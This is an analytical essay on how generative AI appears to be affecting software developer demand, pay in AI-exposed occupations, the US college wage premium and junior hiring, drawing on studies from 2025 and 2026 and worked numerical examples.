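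Developer postings on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, and postings in AI-exposed occupations had started falling before ChatGPT existed. AI could do far less coding then than it can now, so most of that fall was probably a correction after the pandemic, made worse by higher interest rates. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap that opened in mid-2024, and of the shift from junior to senior developers, which was larger in software than in similar occupations. But postings have risen since early 2025, while coding tools have improved a great deal, which suggests that AI's effect on demand for developers isn't simply negative.

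### Pay

Employment in an occupation can grow while its pay falls, as happens to computer occupations in Hosseini and Lichtinger's simulation. So we can't tell from Bessen's figures whether programmers still earn a skill premium.

Programmers' pay has not collapsed so far. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages around 2022 and conclude that the main effect has been on the number of jobs. The median developer earned $65.38 an hour in May 2025, more than six times Huntley's figure of $10.42 for AI-written software. Programmers at the 10th percentile earned $27.74, nearly four times the federal minimum wage.

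Official figures show programmers' pay growing slowly. Their median pay rose by 16% between 2019 and 2025 before adjusting for inflation, according to WageDex, compared with 24.5% for a typical occupation. It roughly kept up with prices until 2022, but over the next three years it rose by only 2.6% while consumer prices rose by about 10%, a fall of around 7% in real terms.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the combined median pay of software developers and testers at $134,040 in 2025, up 2.0% from $131,450 a year earlier. The median for all occupations rose by 3.0%, so developers and testers went from earning 2.66 times the overall median to 2.63 times, a very small fall over a single year.

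Even the larger fall for programmers may not mean that individual people took a pay cut. Suppose a programmer who earns $120,000 becomes a "software developer" at the same salary. That salary is above the median for programmers but below the median for developers, so the change of title tends to lower both medians. The more employers relabel their better-paid programmers as developers, the lower both medians will be.

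The shift toward senior staff has the opposite effect. Suppose a company has 50 junior developers on $80,000 and 50 senior ones on $160,000, an average of $120,000. If it cuts ten of the juniors, the average rises to about $124,400 although nobody got a raise. If it then cut everyone's pay by 3.5%, the average would still be slightly above $120,000. Modest pay cuts could therefore have happened despite the steady average that Crane and Soto found, and only wage records that follow the same people from year to year would show them.

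## Has pay fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI?

Programmers' average pay has been fairly steady, but some programmers could still have taken pay cuts, and programming is only one occupation. Several studies have compared pay across hundreds of occupations with more and less AI exposure. One finds that pay in exposed occupations has fallen well behind, while another, which uses payroll records, finds almost no difference.

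### Comparing pay before and after ChatGPT

The strongest evidence of a fall comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), which compares how real pay changed in occupations more and less exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paper covers American knowledge industries, such as finance, information and professional services, and measures exposure with ratings, not records of use.

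Suppose a bank employs financial analysts, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and security guards, whose work isn't. If the guards' pay rises by 6% after 2022 and the analysts' by 1%, the analysts' pay has fallen by about 5% relative to the guards'. This gap measures the effect of AI exposure only if the two groups' pay would have moved together without AI. Pay in more and less exposed occupations did move together between 2018 and 2022, which supports that assumption.

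The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

| Measure of pay | Whose pay it covers | Latest year | Relative fall since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official median hourly pay | Everyone in the occupation | 2025 | 4.9% |
| Posted wages | Jobs whose advertisements state the pay | 2026 (to June) | 8.7% |
| Starting wages | People in new positions | 2026 (to June) | 10.8% |

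The official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. The other two come from Revelio, a company that builds employment histories from online résumés and professional profiles. Few people list their salary on a profile, so Revelio estimates starting wages from job postings, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey, taking into account the firm, job title, location and seniority. The 10.8% fall is therefore partly a model's estimate, but posted wages, which don't depend on that model, also fell.

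The official data and the data on starting wages differ by more than the table suggests, because the table compares pay over a different gap in exposure for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure is about 0.6 in the official data but only about 0.43 in the data on starting wages. Over a gap of 0.6, the fall in starting wages would be about 15%, three times the official figure.

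Azar and colleagues control for several other possible causes. In the official data, they compare occupations only within the same industry and year. In Revelio's data, they compare them within the same firm and year, so higher interest rates or a bad year for the whole firm can't explain the gap. They also control for how well each occupation suits remote work. Changes in new workers' education, experience, sex and race explain little of the fall in starting wages. In their strictest test, they compare jobs in the same detailed occupation that had slightly different mixes of specialities before ChatGPT, and they still find a fall.

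### How solid is the official figure?

The official estimate depends heavily on how the researchers weight their data. The main version gives extra weight to jobs whose exposure is unusual for their type, so that the more and less exposed jobs resemble each other in other ways. Without these weights, the estimated average fall in pay since 2022 is about 1.3%, rather than 4.6%, over the same gap in exposure. With another reasonable set of weights, it is about 7%. All three estimates are negative, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

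The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. New hires' pay should fall first, because firms rarely cut the pay of people they already employ. But in the official data for 2024, pay for everyone in the occupation had fallen by 6.7% in relative terms, while starting wages had fallen by only about 4%. The official 2024 figures also pool three years of surveys, about half of them from before ChatGPT, so AI would have had to reduce pay very quickly to produce a fall that large.

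Azar and colleagues find no detectable change in employment in the official data, and suggest that AI has affected pay before jobs. But their estimate is too imprecise to show that employment held steady. Over the same gap in exposure, it is consistent with anything from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 10%. The slowdown Crane and Soto found among coders would fit easily within that range.

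### Junior jobs and moves between employers

Starting wages fell most in junior positions. By 2026, the relative fall was about 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level ones and 1.8% for senior ones, though the senior figure is not statistically significant. "Junior" refers to rank, not age, and many people over 40 hold junior jobs. Pay fell for junior workers of every age, and the largest estimate is for those over 40.

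The 10.8% fall for all positions is larger than the fall at any of the three ranks, which ranges from 1.8% to 7.5%. If pay had fallen only within ranks, the overall fall should be within that range. Part of the overall fall may therefore come from new positions shifting toward lower ranks, or from differences between the samples, since each rank's estimate uses a different set of firms and jobs.

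Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to change employers. Over the same percentile range, the share who moved directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, a 29% drop from its average before ChatGPT. The share who left a job and didn't soon start another did not change significantly. The fall in job changes matters for pay because outside offers are one of the main ways workers get raises.

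### Have employers gained power over pay?

If workers rarely leave over pay, an employer can pay them less than they add to revenue, which economists call monopsony power. To measure it, Azar and colleagues estimated the separation elasticity, the percentage fall in the rate at which workers leave when their pay rises by one percent. A low elasticity means employers can hold down pay without losing many workers.

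They then used a standard formula to turn the elasticity into a pay gap:

(value − pay)/pay = 1/(2η)

- "Value" is the revenue that one more worker adds.
- η is the separation elasticity, written as a positive number.

The formula includes a 2 because higher pay both reduces departures and attracts recruits, and it assumes that these two responses are equally strong. The rest of the formula follows from the employer choosing the most profitable wage. To attract one more worker, the firm has to raise pay for its existing staff too, so it stops hiring while an extra worker would still add more value than the wage.

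Among the most exposed fifth of workers, the elasticity fell from 5.16 before ChatGPT to 2.95 afterwards, so the gap between the value workers add and their pay rose from 9.7% to 17.0% of pay. A worker who adds $110 of value an hour would have earned about $100 an hour before ChatGPT and about $94 now.

The same calculation gives a similar result for workers with little exposure, which weakens this otherwise plausible explanation for the fall in relative pay. The last row of the table shows how much pay would fall if workers' value to the firm stayed the same.

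| | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Separation elasticity, before and after | 1.87, then 1.36 | 5.16, then 2.95 |
| Gap as a share of pay, before and after | 26.7%, then 36.9% | 9.7%, then 17.0% |
| Implied change in pay | −7% | −6% |

For the three groups in between, the implied fall is 9 to 10%. Employers seem to have gained power over nearly all workers, as we would expect when a very tight labour market cools. The gap grew by a larger proportion in the most exposed jobs, but only because it started small there. So employer power, at least as this formula measures it, doesn't explain why exposed occupations fell behind the others. Weaker demand for exposed work is a more likely explanation. Azar and colleagues treat the formula as an illustration, and say that weaker demand could itself make workers less willing to leave their jobs.

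### What payroll records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed occupations, at any age, although they found a large gap in employment between young workers in the two groups. They used records from the payroll company ADP, and their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026.

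As with programmers, an average like this could hide a fall in pay if firms hire fewer beginners. So Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires.

Among people who stayed, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure for young new hires, and it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. These starting-pay results conflict directly with the fall in starting wages that Azar and colleagues report.

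Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which tend to be larger in well-paid exposed jobs. Firms could have cut these without changing salaries. But that wouldn't explain the conflicting evidence on new hires, because job advertisements mostly state base pay too.

Base pay has barely moved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may be because wages are slow to adjust, or because the opposite effects that Autor and Thompson describe are cancelling out. In the second case, the average change across all exposed occupations could be close to zero even if AI had raised pay a lot in some and cut it in others.

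According to *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), the consulting firm PwC analysed more than a billion job postings and found that wages grew significantly faster in roles where AI complements expertise than in roles where it lowers the skill required.

### Evidence from people who use AI

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared the earnings of Danish workers who used AI chatbots with those of workers who didn't. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users saw no significant change in earnings relative to non-users, and the estimates ruled out an average effect of more than about 2%.

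Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time on average, so they and their employers had little gain to share. The study also covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less than it can now. Many Danish workers' pay depends on collective agreements, so it is less likely to fall quickly than pay in the United States.

Comparing users with non-users can also miss the occupation-wide fall in pay that pessimists expect. Suppose AI lets many more people do an accountant's work, and accountants' pay falls by 5%. Accountants who use AI and those who don't would both earn 5% less, so the comparison would show no effect.

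American data suggest that AI skills can raise an individual's pay even while pay in the occupation falls. Azar and colleagues found that new hires who listed AI skills on their profiles earned about 8 to 9% more than others in the same occupation, firm and city, but starting wages tended to fall where more workers listed such skills.

The premium may partly reflect who learns to use AI. In a survey of 1,005 American workers, those who resisted AI earned about 20% less than those who embraced it. But Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* that managers and other high earners may be more likely to adopt it.

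### The Apollo estimate

Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo, produced the estimate that attracted the most press attention, including Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude and counted an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half of its tasks. They estimate that after 2023, real pay in those occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly than in others. They detected no change in employment.

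Only 11 of the 321 occupations in the study count as highly exposed, and the result depends on the threshold used to classify them. If the threshold is 40% of tasks instead of 50%, the estimate shrinks to 1.9%. At 60%, it is 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok say this fits a pattern in which workers in the most exposed occupations suffer most, but the 60% threshold, which is the strictest, gives the smallest estimate.

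Pay also doesn't seem to have fallen generally across the occupations the paper lists. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by 6.1% for computer programmers but rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives, who make up nearly half the workers in the highly exposed group, and by 3.2% for data entry workers. Across all 321 occupations, real pay rose by an average of 0.4%.

The estimate can still be negative because it compares average pay in 2023–2025 with average pay in 2015–2022, and gives each occupation equal weight, however many people work in it. If pay in exposed occupations had fallen steadily relative to pay in other occupations by about 1.2% a year since 2015, this method would show a fall of about 6.7% even if that trend had not changed when ChatGPT appeared.

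Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks AI could well be pushing down pay in some jobs but considers Apollo's sample too small to show it. He also says technology firms' earlier over-hiring could have held down programmers' pay even without AI. Both points come from 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story from September 2026.

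Acemoglu goes further in the same report and sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group. Many occupations still make little use of specialised AI tools. But he expects AI to affect pay eventually. Because Americans have a weak safety net and change jobs often, many who lose work may have to accept lower pay elsewhere, so AI could reduce wages more than employment.

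### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because some cover only new hires and others cover all staff. A large fall in starting pay can produce only a small fall in average pay across all staff. Suppose starting pay in an occupation falls by 10%, existing staff keep their pay, and firms replace 15% of their staff each year. Average pay then falls by only 1.5% in the first year and by about 4% after three years.

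But this can't explain why the two sets of results for new hires differ. Part of the difference may come from the industries covered. Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm and look only at knowledge industries. They find the largest falls in information and finance, and none in administrative services. The payroll sample covers the whole economy, but overrepresents manufacturers and large firms. Its results are also grouped by age, while Azar and colleagues group workers by rank. But they also find a fall among junior workers under 30, so the difference in grouping probably isn't the main reason.

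A big advantage of the payroll records is that they contain the salaries people actually receive. If starting pay in exposed jobs had fallen by a tenth, some sign of it should appear there. A relative fall of a few percent is easier to believe, and would fit the lower official estimates and the slower raises that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among people who stayed in exposed jobs.

All the American estimates of a fall are also relative to pay in less exposed jobs, so they don't show that anyone became poorer. The analysts in the earlier example got a small raise. Zipperer explains why the gap could widen even if exposed workers lose nothing. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, firms can spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand and pay for other workers. Some of the gap would then come from gains in the less exposed jobs.

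However, real wages and salaries in the United States fell by 0.4% overall in the year to June 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, so pay in an occupation that lagged the average by even a few percent probably fell in real terms too. This evidence doesn't justify blaming AI for the overall fall, because a study that compares occupations with each other can't detect anything that affects them all equally.

Even the largest of these estimates, a relative fall of 10.8% (about 0.11 log points), is only roughly a fifth of a skill premium of 0.575. Pay in exposed occupations can also fall without the premium falling, because many highly exposed jobs, such as data entry and customer service, don't require a degree. If pay in those jobs falls more than pay in exposed professional jobs, AI could widen the gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

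## Is AI shrinking the college wage premium?

The college wage premium in the United States has been falling since 2022. It measures the gap between skilled and unskilled pay more directly than studies of occupations exposed to AI do.

Before that, the college wage premium had risen for decades. In Katz's series, the premium shrank between 1914 and 1950, recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, and dipped in the 1970s, when a surge of new graduates entered the workforce. It rose strongly from 1980 because computers increased demand for graduates while the supply of graduates grew more slowly than before. Average schooling had increased by nearly 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but increased by less than 0.3 for those born over the next four decades.

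Researchers give different dates for when the college wage premium stopped rising. Katz describes it as flat since 2015, while McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, describes it as stagnating after the 1990s. By either account, it stopped rising years before ChatGPT was released.

The main evidence on the recent fall comes from a 2026 study by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, who also found lower starting wages in exposed occupations. The study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, puts the premium at 0.626 log points in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. Graduates therefore went from earning about 87% more per hour than workers without a bachelor's degree to about 78% more. The comparison group includes people who had some education after high school.

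The same measure was about 51% in 1979 and is now back at its mid-1990s level, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026). In log terms, the premium has lost nearly a quarter of its 1979–2022 rise in four years. That is fast by historical standards, but at the same pace the premium would still take about 45 years to disappear. Barber's *The College Bargain Is Breaking* (2026) reports from official figures that full-time workers with at least a bachelor's degree had median earnings of $1,768 a week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $994 for high school graduates.

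The College Investor reports that graduates' real hourly pay fell by about 2% over the four years, its first decline of this kind since the series began in 1979, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3%. Gains among non-graduates therefore account for about three fifths of the fall in the premium. But if everyone's real pay would normally have grown by 3% over those years, non-graduates got roughly the usual raise, and nearly all of the fall came from graduates falling behind.

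### Did employers want fewer graduates?

Azar and colleagues used the standard supply-and-demand formula to work out why the premium fell. Economists can observe relative pay and the relative supply of graduates, so they calculate relative demand as whatever makes the formula balance:

change in relative demand = s · (change in log premium) + (change in log relative supply)

With s at 1.6, the 0.051 fall in the log premium contributes −0.082 to the change in relative demand. If the relative supply of graduates grew by more than about 8% over the four years, supply alone could explain the lower premium. If it grew by 4%, relative demand must have fallen by about 4%.

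Azar and colleagues conclude that relative demand for graduates fell. The College Investor reports that it fell every year from 2022 to 2026, while the number of graduates kept growing. Their series goes back to 1914 and contains no other sustained period of falling demand. The premium dipped in the 1970s because supply grew faster than demand, which was still rising.

"Demand" is a misleading name for this number, however, because it includes everything except supply that moves relative pay. Suppose several states raise their minimum wages and non-graduates' pay rises by 3% as a result, with nothing else changing. The formula would show relative demand for graduates falling by almost 5%, even though no employer wanted fewer of them. Katz lists unions and minimum wages among the forces that shape pay, but the formula has no separate term for either. So the accounting gives good reason to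 doubt that a glut of graduates caused the fall in the premium, but it can't identify the actual cause.

### Where the 28% comes from

To estimate AI's part, Azar and colleagues gave each worker in the government's household survey an exposure score from 0 to 1, based on ratings of their occupation's tasks. They then checked whether pay grew more slowly after 2022 in occupations with higher scores. By 2026, log wages in fully exposed occupations had fallen by 0.086 relative to those in unexposed ones. The gap between high and low exposure in the official employer data is about 0.6. A gap of that size corresponds to a relative wage fall of roughly 5%, close to the 4.9% they had found in the employer data.

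In 2022 the average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 and the average non-graduate's 0.302, according to The College Investor. The rest is multiplication:

- The difference in exposure is 0.171.
- Multiplied by 0.086, it gives a fall of about 0.015 in the log premium.
- The whole fall was 0.051, so AI exposure accounts for about 28% of it (The College Investor gives a range of 28 to 32%).

Without this part of the fall, graduates would have earned about 80% more than other workers in 2026, instead of 78%.

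The study does not explain the other 72%. AI could also have caused some of it, because the calculation applies the same average effect to graduates and non-graduates. If AI narrowed the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation, the 72% would include that narrowing.

The 28% could equally be too high. Azar and colleagues call their results noncausal because nobody assigned workers to exposed occupations at random. Exposed work is mostly office work, much of it in technology and finance. If something other than AI held down pay in those jobs after 2022, the 28% would include its effect too.

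Pay in occupations exposed to AI may have been lagging before generative AI arrived. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that pay grew 6.5 percentage points less between 2019 and 2023 for each one-unit increase in exposure, but the same comparison for 2015 to 2019 gives 3.9 points. Azar and colleagues found no such gap between 2018 and 2022 when they compared occupations within the same industry, so the earlier lag may be less of a problem in their data. A different exposure index could also explain the disagreement.

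*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), by contrast, finds that graduates' real hourly earnings rose by about 2.6% in occupations more exposed to AI, and that the fall in the number of workers there was mainly among young people without degrees. This is consistent with AI widening the premium, but unemployment among graduates in these occupations also rose by 0.55 percentage points, so average pay may have risen partly because lower-paid graduates lost their jobs.

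Some of the largest losses are among new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial earnings fell by 13% for those with the most AI-exposed majors, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The paper compares graduates with each other, so rising pay at the bottom of the labour market can't explain the fall. But the affected graduates are too few to change the overall premium much. If recent graduates make up a tenth of all working graduates, and a quarter of them had exposed majors, a 13% loss lowers average graduate pay by only about 0.3%.

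### Explanations that don't need AI

Growth in demand for graduates began to slow long before ChatGPT. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) extended the supply-and-demand model to treat workers of different ages and sexes separately, since women have become a much larger part of the graduate workforce. They fitted it to US data from the early 1960s to 2023 and attribute the premium's stagnation mainly to slower growth in demand for graduates. This slowdown would also help explain why Katz's simpler model overestimates the premium for the 2020s.

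Some economists think that technology has stopped favouring graduates. Cleveland Fed researchers (2025) assume that employers can substitute between graduates and other workers more easily than earlier studies assumed. On that assumption, graduates' productivity relative to other workers has not grown since about 2000. The researchers project that the premium will decline over the coming decades because the share of graduates keeps rising. Hassan and colleagues also expected a decline as the technologies of the computer age became standard.

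These explanations account better for a flat or slowly declining premium than for a fall of 0.051 in four years. If technology favoured neither group, the whole fall would have to come from supply, and with s at 1.6 the relative number of graduates would have to grow by about 2% a year. If substitution is easier, as the Cleveland researchers assume, the number would have to grow faster, by about 5% a year with s at 4. So something besides the old slowdown probably happened after 2022.

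Fast wage growth at the bottom is a strong candidate for explaining the narrower premium. The pandemic-era shortage of workers that Autor describes raised pay most in jobs that rarely need a degree. This fits the 3.3% rise in non-graduates' real pay since 2022, but it fits the 2% fall in graduates' real pay less well, since a waiter's raise doesn't directly cut an accountant's salary. Raises at the bottom could reduce graduates' real pay indirectly by pushing up prices, but high interest rates and the slump in technology hiring are more direct reasons for graduates' pay to have lagged.

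Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, doesn't think AI is driving the change, but gave no reason. The timing offers his view some support, because employers' relative demand for graduates was already falling in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised any work around AI. This suggests that something else started the fall, unless employers cut back because of what they expected AI to do.

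### What a year of schooling or experience is worth

The college premium combines pay differences between occupations with pay differences within them. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) examines only the differences within occupations, testing whether an extra year of schooling or of experience still raises pay as much as it did before ChatGPT.

Their argument starts from two kinds of knowledge. School mostly teaches codified knowledge, which people can write down and AI can now supply. Practice teaches tacit knowledge, such as a negotiator's sense of when the other side is about to give in. In their model, AI's codified knowledge is a perfect substitute for the worker's own, and the return to a year of schooling is

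r = λ · θ · h

- λ is the percentage by which a year of schooling adds to a worker's codified knowledge.
- θ is the weight of codified knowledge in what the worker produces.
- h is the share of that knowledge that comes from the worker and not from AI.

Suppose λ is 15%, θ is 0.5 and the worker supplies all the codified knowledge, so h is 1. A year of schooling then raises pay by 7.5%. If AI supplies 8% of that knowledge, h falls to 0.92 and the return falls to 6.9%. The graduate may be more productive than before, but someone with less schooling has gained more from AI.

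Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the government's household survey from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers and waiters. They found that the return to a year of schooling fell from about 7.5% to 6.9% in the most exposed group and stayed at 1.7% in the least exposed group. (The paper calls 0.01 a log point, so its headline figure of −0.55 means a fall of 0.0055 in log wages per year of schooling.) The pay advantage from four years of college within an exposed occupation would shrink from about 35% to 32%.

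The result depends on how the researchers treat very high earners. To protect privacy, the survey doesn't record the exact pay of people above a cap, who make up 11.5% of the sample in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the others. In April 2023 the Census Bureau began replacing the fixed cap with a monthly average for top earners. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues treated those averages as people's real pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09. They consider this test too harsh because it gives every top earner in a month the same wage, whatever their schooling. A fairer test, which applies the old cap to all years, gives a fall of 0.53.

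Two other results are harder to explain if AI is the cause. The return to schooling fell most in the first year after ChatGPT's release, by 0.91, although AI has become far more capable and widespread since. The researchers also found a fall of similar size when they compared two groups of occupations with low exposure to AI. In that comparison, unlike in their main one, the gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, but the result still shows that the return to schooling can fall by this much for reasons unrelated to AI. They also cite a working paper by Absawy that uses the same survey and finds a rising education premium. They think the rise could partly reflect the change in how the survey records top earners.

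In occupations exposed to AI, the return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 percentage points for workers three years into their careers, hardly changed at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that judgement becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is easy to get, and people gain judgement fastest early in their careers. Later on, more of what they know is tied to older tools and routines, which AI makes less useful. The rise for early-career workers is much weaker with the exposure ratings that Azar and colleagues used, and the fall for late-career workers may have begun before ChatGPT, so neither result is certain.

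A higher return to early experience means that pay climbs more steeply in the first years, which leaves beginners further behind experienced workers. The paper estimates that a graduate with fifteen years' experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3% less than they would have if pay had changed as it did in unexposed occupations. Its figures imply a loss of about 5% for a graduate with three years' experience.

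## If AI helps beginners most, why are fewer of them being hired?

Early experiments suggested that AI would help beginners catch up with experienced colleagues. In the best known of these, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a large company that gave them an AI assistant to suggest replies during live chats. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare the two groups. The assistant helped agents resolve about 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled barely improved. The researchers think the assistant's suggestions spread the best agents' habits to the others.

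*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) describes the same pattern in experiments on writing, consulting and software development. In a trial with 758 consultants, those who had performed below average improved by 43% with GPT-4 and the others by 17%, according to *Who the Agent Rewards*.

If AI helps beginners most, employers should want more of them. Suppose a senior agent costs $60 an hour and resolves ten problems in that time, while a beginner costs $35 and resolves five. Each problem costs the firm $6 with the senior agent and $7 with the beginner. If AI raises the beginner's output by 34% and leaves the senior agent's unchanged, the beginner's cost per problem falls to about $5.20, and the firm saves money by hiring beginners.

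Newer tools can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting a reply, and people with some skill seem to get more out of them. In Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, only about 15% of novices' sessions met a strict test of success, compared with 28 to 33% for people with intermediate or expert skill. The analysis wasn't an experiment, and most novices might have achieved nothing without the tool, so it could still have helped them most, even though they hadn't caught up with more skilled users. Intermediate users came close to experts, so the skill that matters here may be fairly basic.

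*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, an experiment by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, also found that AI closed only part of the gap. Consultants given ChatGPT and some training did better on data science tasks outside their own field than colleagues without ChatGPT, but not as well as expert data scientists.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Employers have not responded by hiring more beginners. Junior software vacancies and starting pay for junior staff have fallen in relative terms, and employment of young workers has fallen across AI-exposed occupations generally. The main evidence for the fall in employment is the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which they updated in August 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell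 by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the others. There are actually 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

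Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

The fall also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether the user hands a task to Claude or works on it with Claude. Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. The effect shrank with age and was small for workers over 30. Where people mostly used AI as an assistant, much as they did in the experiments, employment grew slightly faster among workers over 40, but there was no reliable effect on young workers.

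### How much of the gap is due to AI?

The table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after controlling for other differences between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that this gap measures AI's effect.

| Control | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
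| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for education makes the largest difference, but it is hard to say which figure is better. If the job market for young graduates got worse for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of that effect.

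The gap between exposed and other jobs was also changing before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, which returned the gap to its 2018–19 level by late 2022, but it can't easily explain the next 17, because they took young people's relative employment below its level before the boom.

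Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 2 points in the national American Community Survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than other jobs. Young people whom large private firms no longer hire may be finding similar work at schools, hospitals and government offices, though changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey could explain some of the difference.

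Government employment records support the direction of the payroll results. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025.

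None of this has produced a surge in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. But graduates who settle for another kind of job aren't counted as unemployed.

The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* does capture them, because it links college records to earnings in any industry. It sorts majors into ten groups by the AI exposure of the jobs earlier graduates took. In the most exposed group, the chance of having a job in the quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points after ChatGPT's release. About half of the group's 13% fall in initial earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail, according to *College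 grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026). The rest came from lower earnings within industries.

Many of these graduates later changed jobs and narrowed the gap, but they had not fully caught up by the end of the study. AI may not have caused all of the loss. Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that earnings in the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT.

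### Firms that adopted AI

All these studies compare occupations, industries or majors. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms, which make the hiring decisions. They used résumés and job postings covering more than 280,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. Junior employment at adopters then fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment stayed on its earlier path. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gives about the same result, so a bad year for the whole firm can't explain it. Here too, most of the fall came from reduced hiring.

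The fall began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. It looks less likely now that those firms overestimated AI, because AI has improved a great deal since then and the shortfall in the payroll data has kept growing. If they had overestimated it, junior hiring should have recovered once they noticed.

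### A better worker with fewer tasks

The experiments measured how well people did a task they were given, so they couldn't show whether employers would keep giving that task to people. Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation is that AI helps juniors with some tasks and takes away others.

Suppose a junior employee works 40 hours a week. AI takes over tasks that filled 16 of those hours, and it makes the employee 34% more productive at the rest, which now take about 18 hours, down from 24. To produce the same output, the firm now needs about 18 hours of junior work instead of 40. It will keep all its juniors only if it sells more than twice as much or gives them work that seniors used to do.

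Their model gives a general rule for the tasks that juniors keep, when the firm's output and wages stay the same:

(labour needed after AI)/(labour needed before) = c · (1 + d)^(q − 1)

- d is the gain in juniors' productivity, or 0.34 in the example.
- q is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily the firm can do more of one task and less of another.
- c is at most 1, and gets smaller as AI lowers the firm's costs.

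In the example, the firm needs a fixed mix of tasks, so q is 0 and c is 1. The labour needed falls to 1/1.34, or about 75% of what it was. If q is above 1, faster juniors can lead the firm to use more of the tasks they do, and the labour needed may rise instead.
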